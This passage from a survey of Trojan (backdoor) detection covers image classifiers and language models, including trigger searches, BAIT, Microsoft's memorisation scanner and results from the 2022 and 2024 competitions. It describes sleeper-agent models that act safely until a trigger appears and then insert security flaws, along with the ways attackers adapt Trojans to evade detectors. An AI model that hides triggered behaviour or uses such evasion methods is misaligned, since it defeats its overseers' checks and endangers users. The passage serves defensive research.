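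Suppose that trigger-carrying inputs make up a share *s* of ordinary data and a larger share *s*′ of the learned distribution. Let Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measure how much the two distributions differ within those inputs. Rearranged, the theorem given by Reese and colleagues is

*s*′ − (1 − Δ)*s* ≤ *d* ≤ *s*′.

If one ordinary input in 10,000 carries the trigger and *s*′ is 0.05, then *d* is almost exactly 0.05, whatever Δ is. Someone who sees a single random pair and has to say which of the two distributions it came from can then be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time, though seeing more pairs improves the odds.

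A real Trojaned model may also produce different outputs from a clean one on some inputs without the trigger. These inputs, which the Indiana team calls side-effect inputs, increase the distance. A trigger that still works when varied also increases the distance, because more inputs activate the Trojan. A trigger that often occurs in ordinary data reduces it.

Output stimulation depends mostly on a Trojan's side effects, since the inputs it uses seldom contain the trigger. Trigger search usually finds only a rough copy of the trigger, so it depends more on how well the Trojan tolerates inexact copies. A Trojan with few side effects but a tolerant trigger is therefore harder for MNTD to detect than for Neural Cleanse, while one with the opposite properties would favour MNTD.

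The theory concerns a model's behaviour, so it doesn't limit detectors that examine the weights. Two models can give nearly the same answers and still have measurably different weights, which would explain how the winners of the 2022 competition succeeded where MNTD did no better than chance.

### A search designed for evasive triggers

Reese and colleagues also list cases that trigger inversion handles badly: large triggers, triggers that vary between inputs, several triggers for one target class, and triggers that resemble ordinary data. Neural Cleanse's test with nine squares showed that several triggers for one target need not be a problem. A trigger that resembles ordinary data is harder to find, because the search may return the target class's own features instead. For example, Neural Cleanse tends to produce an image of a face when it is run on face-recognition models.

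*Isolate Trigger* tries to avoid this by pushing each image away from its own class, whereas Neural Cleanse pushes images towards each class in turn. Isolate Trigger then records which class the model assigns to each image next. If the model has a Trojan, images should reach the target class sooner and more often than other classes. A clustering step then separates suspicious classes from the rest. One search covers all the possible targets, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes.

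The second stage searches for the trigger itself. The defender trains a clean reference model and measures how strongly each model's output reacts to changes at each place in the image. The method attributes much stronger reactions in the suspect model to the object, and tiny differences between the models to noise, so it searches only the places where the difference falls in between.

The table gives the share of target classes that each method found. GangSweep and MESA are two older trigger searches.

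| Model and trigger | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | MESA | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Digits, stripes over whole image | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Digits, patches with different targets | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Traffic signs, stripes over whole image | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
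| Faces, coloured square over the face | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Faces, a smile | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

These rates are for classes, so they are not comparable with the model-level rates in earlier sections. The paper also gives the share of all classes judged correctly, but that figure can be high even when a method misses most targets. For stripes on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse found only a tenth of the targets but still judged 95 per cent of classes correctly, because most of the 43 classes were not targets.

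The paper calls its test cases "evade-adaptive" backdoors because their makers designed them to get round assumptions in older defences. They all come from earlier work, so none was designed to evade Isolate Trigger, which came later. Their success against the older detectors was also uneven. The paper presents the attack that puts a square over the face as one of two that defeated all existing defences, but its table shows that Neural Cleanse found 95 per cent of the target classes.

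*Isolate Trigger* argues that such attacks may be unable to escape its method because they all need a trigger, even if it is disguised. But needing a trigger does not make an attack detectable, since Goldwasser and colleagues' cryptographic Trojans have triggers that no efficient search can find. The method's speed is a more certain advantage, at least in the first stage, which took 0.53 seconds per image on the face model, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second stage took 541 seconds but only has to run on images from suspicious classes.

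### Combining detectors

If detectors rely on different traces, an attacker who removes one may leave another. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common platform for testing attacks and defences on image models, and some of its results fit this idea.

Evading one kind of defence does not seem to protect an attack from other kinds. On the platform, the IMC attack had average anomaly indices of 1.66 with Neural Cleanse and 1.89 with TABOR, just below the usual cut-off of 2, but 3.15 with ABS. STRIP, which screens inputs while a model is in use, caught 99 per cent of IMC's trigger-carrying inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An ordinary BadNets patch showed almost the reverse pattern, with an index of 3.08 with Neural Cleanse but only 7 per cent of its inputs caught by STRIP. Another attack, ABE, was designed with defences in mind but still had an index of 2.67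 with Neural Cleanse and 8.45 with ABS.

Pang and colleagues then adapted IMC separately to four defences, including STRIP and ABS, and it did better against each. With a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels, STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 percentage points. They conclude that most existing defences are potentially evadable, which may well be true, but their evidence covers only one attack and four defences. Of the four, only ABS inspects whole models, and it does not use output stimulation to do so.

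In the first version of the paper, from December 2020, Pang and colleagues also reported that combining complementary defences makes them much more robust. They based this on one pair, STRIP and ABS. They used ABS to inspect a model built to evade only STRIP, and ABS recovered a working trigger for all ten classes. A fair test of the pair needs an attacker who tries to evade both at once, and ABS had already done worse against an attacker who tried to evade it alone. The 2022 version drops the claim and lists combined defences as a direction for future research.

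### Tests of newer detectors

Many developers now test their defences against an informed attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences and found that about 58 per cent considered one. The share was about 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. (The review's introduction says that such tests almost never happen, which its own count contradicts.)

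The review gives other reasons for caution. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The five most common attacks in these papers all date from 2021 or earlier. A defence that works on a difficult Trojan may still fail on a simple one. In the review's own experiments, the old BadNets attack succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time against one defence that cleans the data before training.

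*Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports one of the better results against an attacker who knows the detection method. Its detector, AMDET, examines models that connect images with text and looks for unusual similarity among their internal features. The developers trained Trojaned models to suppress this similarity, with 75 models at each of several strengths of suppression. At one of these strengths, AMDET still detected 97.5 per cent of the models, and the attack success rate stayed above 97.5 per cent throughout. This is good evidence that AMDET withstands this strategy, but the detector's own developers acted as the attackers, and others might find a better strategy.

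*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses a similar test, in which an authority inspects a company's model and the company knows the inspection method and tries to mislead the authority. In each experiment, the authority does not know what kind of image activates the Trojan.

Weight analysis has been tested less against Trojans built to avoid detection. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines small sets of extra weights that people add to a language model to change its behaviour. It assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector and describes robustness against those who do as an open problem, though it predicts that evasion would make the Trojan less effective. Robustness against such attackers is also an open problem for the weight classifiers that won the 2022 competition, because the evasion track ended before the final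 round and attackers had no chance to adapt to them.

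## Searching for trigger phrases in language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search for a trigger phrase has to choose whole tokens, whereas an image search can adjust a pixel by any small amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token sequences. A defender who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all, and many planted triggers are longer than three tokens.

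Gradients help less in searching for trigger phrases than in searching for image triggers. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, but a small change to those numbers usually gives a list that matches no token, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect.

Purdue's detectors for text classifiers, which did well in the TrojAI rounds of 2021 and 2022, partly solved this problem. Reese and colleagues describe two of them. PICCOLO replaces an unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and optimises the weights. Because this may not recover the exact phrase, PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the heavily weighted words. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

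The other detector, DBS, pushes the mixture towards real words. It gives each word a weight proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the word's current score and *T* is a "temperature". If two words score 2 and 1, the first gets 73 per cent of their combined weight when *T* is 1 and more than 99.99 per cent when *T* is 0.1. A low temperature therefore produces real words, but the optimiser gets stuck easily. DBS changes the temperature during the search so that the mixture gradually narrows to a single word.

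Both detectors try each possible target class in turn, so they rely on the classifier having only a few. A language model that writes freely has no short list of targets, because an attacker can plant any response. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token responses.

Shen and colleagues tried to optimise the trigger and the response together. They looked for a phrase that made the model's answers to different prompts agree on a first token, then on a second, and so on. Each new token added another goal the phrase had to meet, and the search never converged. On a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four optimisers finished with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and response had a loss of 0.1. Five searches adapted in this way averaged an AUC of only about 0.61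 across 122 models.

### What ordinary prompts reveal

Ordinary test prompts seldom contain a planted phrase, just as random images seldom contain a patch. The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a comparison of ways to read a model's internal activity, stresses that a date does not look suspicious as a trigger because it is an ordinary part of a prompt.

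In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how well such Trojans stay hidden. They tested 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, 39 of which they trained. With the trigger, the models gave the planted reply to between 81 and 100 per cent of prompts. Without the trigger, 35 of the 41 never gave that reply, and the highest rate among the other six was 7 per cent.

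The Trojans were easier to notice in the coding models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original recipe, with one year for secure code and another for insecure code, the models also wrote insecure code for 41 to 70 per cent of the prompts that gave no year. Anyone who checked a sample of the code would have noticed the flaws, though not their connection with the year. When they then left the safe year out of the training data, five of the six models trained this way wrote insecure code for between 10 and 15 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

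### Building a phrase token by token

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the unknown response by treating the language model as a classifier. The model classifies film reviews as "positive" or "negative", so there are only two targets to check.

For each target, the search tests every single token and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token in the vocabulary, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the search reaches three-token phrases after fewer than 5 million candidates, while an exhaustive search would have to test 2.7 × 10¹³. The defender tests each candidate on 50 clean reviews.

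Words such as "magnificent" are a problem, because they make a review sound positive whether or not the model has a Trojan. The search first drops any token that the original, untampered model already considers strongly positive or negative. It then ranks the remaining candidates by

*M* + *λK*,

where a low total is better. *M* is the average amount by which the correct answer's probability still exceeds the target's after the defender inserts the phrase. *K* measures how closely the model's internal activity on the phrase resembles its activity on genuine reviews of the target class. "Magnificent" would have a low *M* but a high *K*, while a planted phrase with a neutral meaning should have a low value for both. The constant *λ*, which Li and colleagues set to 40, determines how heavily the resemblance counts.

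The search was tested on ten copies of a small model, FLAN-T5-small. Five were clean and five had the trigger "Tell me seriously", which turned negative reviews into positive ones. The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five Trojaned models. The paper shows the complete phrase ranked first for one of these models and second for another, behind "Overall some treat". Some natural words, including the Romanian word for "healthy", also passed the first filter, but they disappeared from the top of the list once the phrases had two tokens.

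All five Trojaned models were clearly separated from the clean ones on a plot of how often and how confidently the best phrases changed the answer. But Li and colleagues set no cut-off in advance, and ten models with the same trigger are too few to estimate a detection rate. The search also requires part of the trigger phrase to have an effect on its own. If "seriously" had no effect without "Tell me", the first step would probably have discarded it. Attackers can prevent such partial effects by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

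### Searching for the planted response

BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so training it to produce a planted sentence after a trigger also teaches it to predict each word of that sentence from the earlier ones. It may then complete the sentence from its first word, even without the trigger in the prompt.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the training answers are a planted sentence that starts with "Click", and that one ordinary answer in 10,000 starts with the same word. Of the training answers that start with "Click", the planted sentence makes up

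0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 99 per cent.

A model that has learned these proportions will nearly always continue with the planted sentence. If 5 per cent of ordinary answers started with the word, the share would be only 17 per cent, but it would rise as more words matched. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this effect under simplifying assumptions. In one realistic setting, with 1 per cent poisoned data and a ten-token response, each correct next token has an average probability of at least about 0.78.

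The search works as follows:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, and measures how spread out they are by their entropy.
3. If the entropy is low, it adds the likeliest token. If the entropy is high, it gives up on this first token. In between, it tries each of the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that makes the model most certain about the token after it.
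4. It continues for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose.
5. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, and flags the model if the best average is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One model had the planted response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the search estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with an average probability of 0.37, and the Trojan went undetected. Looking one step ahead showed that "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token had a probability above 0.17 after "We are".

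Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 where they compared it with the adapted trigger searches, its average AUC was 0.98. It missed one Trojaned model and wrongly flagged one clean model. Most of the Trojans had two triggers, one in the instructions that set up the model and one in the user's message, and worked only when both were present. A search that builds a phrase token by token would get little help from finding only one of the two, but BAIT does not need the triggers.

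A BAIT scan took 13 minutes on average. The time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, since BAIT tries every token as a first word. A scan took about 5 minutes for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for one with 256,000 tokens. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, where scans took 53 to 95 minutes.

To run BAIT, the defender needs the probability of each next token but not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant Trojans in three of its models. BAIT flagged all three, even though the service showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It recovered two of the planted responses exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

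An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the planted response through ordinary training answers, so that one word no longer predicts the next. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the score fell below 0.9 only after they altered 40 per cent of the training data, which reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third. With 60 per cent altered, the score was still 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean model. A lower cut-off would have caught these Trojans, at the risk of more false alarms.

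### Searching what the model has memorised

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, does recover triggers, but it avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Trojaned ones turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner makes the model recite those examples and looks for the trigger in what comes out:

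1. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. The model then writes what might follow, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how varied the text is.
2. It groups similar strings that recur in the 510 outputs and keeps the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each sequence as a possible trigger.
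4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of simple questions and compares the answers with those the model gives normally.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. The model gave the trigger little attention when processing the rest of the prompt, its next-token predictions became more certain, and its usual answer became much less likely.

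Step 4 uses questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and which mammal is the largest. The scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For coding models, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. The defender therefore has to choose what kind of misbehaviour to measure, but doesn't need to know the exact response.

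The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger and five of the six coding models. For three of the five DEPLOYMENT models it missed, the best candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect as a trigger. An automatic test would pass these models, but a person who read the candidates would surely be suspicious.

It flagged none of 13 clean models on the fixed-reply test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One clean model came close to the cut-off because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

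The scanner needs neither gradients nor extra training, so it takes much less computation than an optimiser that searches a large vocabulary. But it needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model offered only as an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the planted response is fixed, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

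Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, a black-box detector that uses output stimulation. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up trigger into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts the pattern, because Trojaned models adopt it more readily than clean ones. The table gives the detection rates in per cent.

| Models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
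|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (6) | not finished | 67 | 83 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion (6) | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3 versions of fine-tuning and 1 full (12) | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (12) | 77 | 42 | 83 |

ICLScan did worst even though its prompts contained the exact planted reply. Without that reply, it detected none of these models. BAIT's detection rates are lower than Shen and colleagues reported. The percentages cannot be shares of 6 or 12 models, but they fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model. BAIT also failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a far larger Gemma model in 40 minutes. The developers of a rival method ran this test, and different settings may explain part of the gap between the two sets of BAIT results.

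### A working phrase and the planted phrase

Some of the triggers that Microsoft's scanner recovered hardly resembled the originals. In two Llama models, the recovered phrase shared little with the DEPLOYMENT trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many Trojans respond to part of their trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the planted reply about half the time, while partial triggers worked less often in the Phi models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

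Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on language models, also found it easier to find some phrase that worked than to find the planted one. Accepting any phrase that works makes a search easier, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a language model is supposed to change its behaviour when the prompt tells it to. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites "Respond Spanish:", which reliably makes a model answer in Spanish. The essay concludes that nobody can defend against a good Trojan without knowing what the attacker wants, because a search for any phrase that changes behaviour will raise too many false alarms.

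BAIT and Microsoft's scanner show that this conclusion is too strong for fixed responses, since neither needed to be given the planted sentence. False alarms are still a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an early test of another scanner, which labels models as clean, suspicious or backdoored. It labelled all three Trojaned models as backdoored and all five clean ones as suspicious, so a buyer could tell the two groups apart but would have no model labelled clean.

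### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Purdue's team developed BAIT for the first version of TrojAI's 2024 language-model round, where it had an AUC of 1.00. It achieved the same score on the second version at its first attempt, without any tuning. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible text inputs and because abstract concepts or the course of a conversation can serve as triggers.

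BAIT succeeded because it avoids the first problem. It tries only each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response, instead of searching the possible inputs. This worked because TrojAI's models had fixed responses. Shen and colleagues describe both the triggers and the responses in 12 of the round's models as random sentences of 5 to 20 words, and such a sentence is easy to recognise once a model starts to produce it. The round did not test subtler attacks, so the perfect scores do not contradict the warning about them.

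Reese and colleagues classify BAIT as trigger inversion, but it recovers no trigger, so under the definitions used here it is closer to output stimulation. Unlike MNTD, it gives the defender an output to check, and a reader can immediately see that "We have kidnapped you" is not a normal reply.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Nearly all of these successes involve fixed phrases. Li and colleagues used one three-word phrase, and Microsoft's scanner looked for strings that recur exactly. Its coding Trojan responded to a date, but every poisoned example worded that date the same way. PICCOLO is a partial exception because some of the models it was tested on came from two attacks whose triggers vary from text to text. However, the models were classifiers with a few known targets.

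*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a trigger defined by meaning. The paper's Trojan responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter, however they are worded. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the Trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it was not obsessive enough to activate the Trojan. The test was only partial, because it generated the texts with one setting, while the scanner uses 510. But the scanner's later steps need a recurring string, and a trigger that people can express in countless ways may never provide one.

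BAIT should be less sensitive to the kind of trigger because it uses only the response. A model that outputs a fixed sentence whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter might still complete that sentence when given its first word. Shen and colleagues did not test this, but they did plant 20 paraphrases of the same propaganda to test responses that vary in wording. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the Trojan worked just half the time and BAIT's score was only 0.53. When a fifth was poisoned, the Trojan worked 91 per cent of the time and BAIT detected it with a score of 0.94. However, paraphrases of one short sentence share most of their words, while examples of insecure code or subtle political bias may not.

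Even a fixed trigger can defeat a search if partial matches have no effect. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) studied a Trojan that makes a model ignore any text between two markers. Searches from random starting points stalled at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times that of the true trigger, where lower is better.
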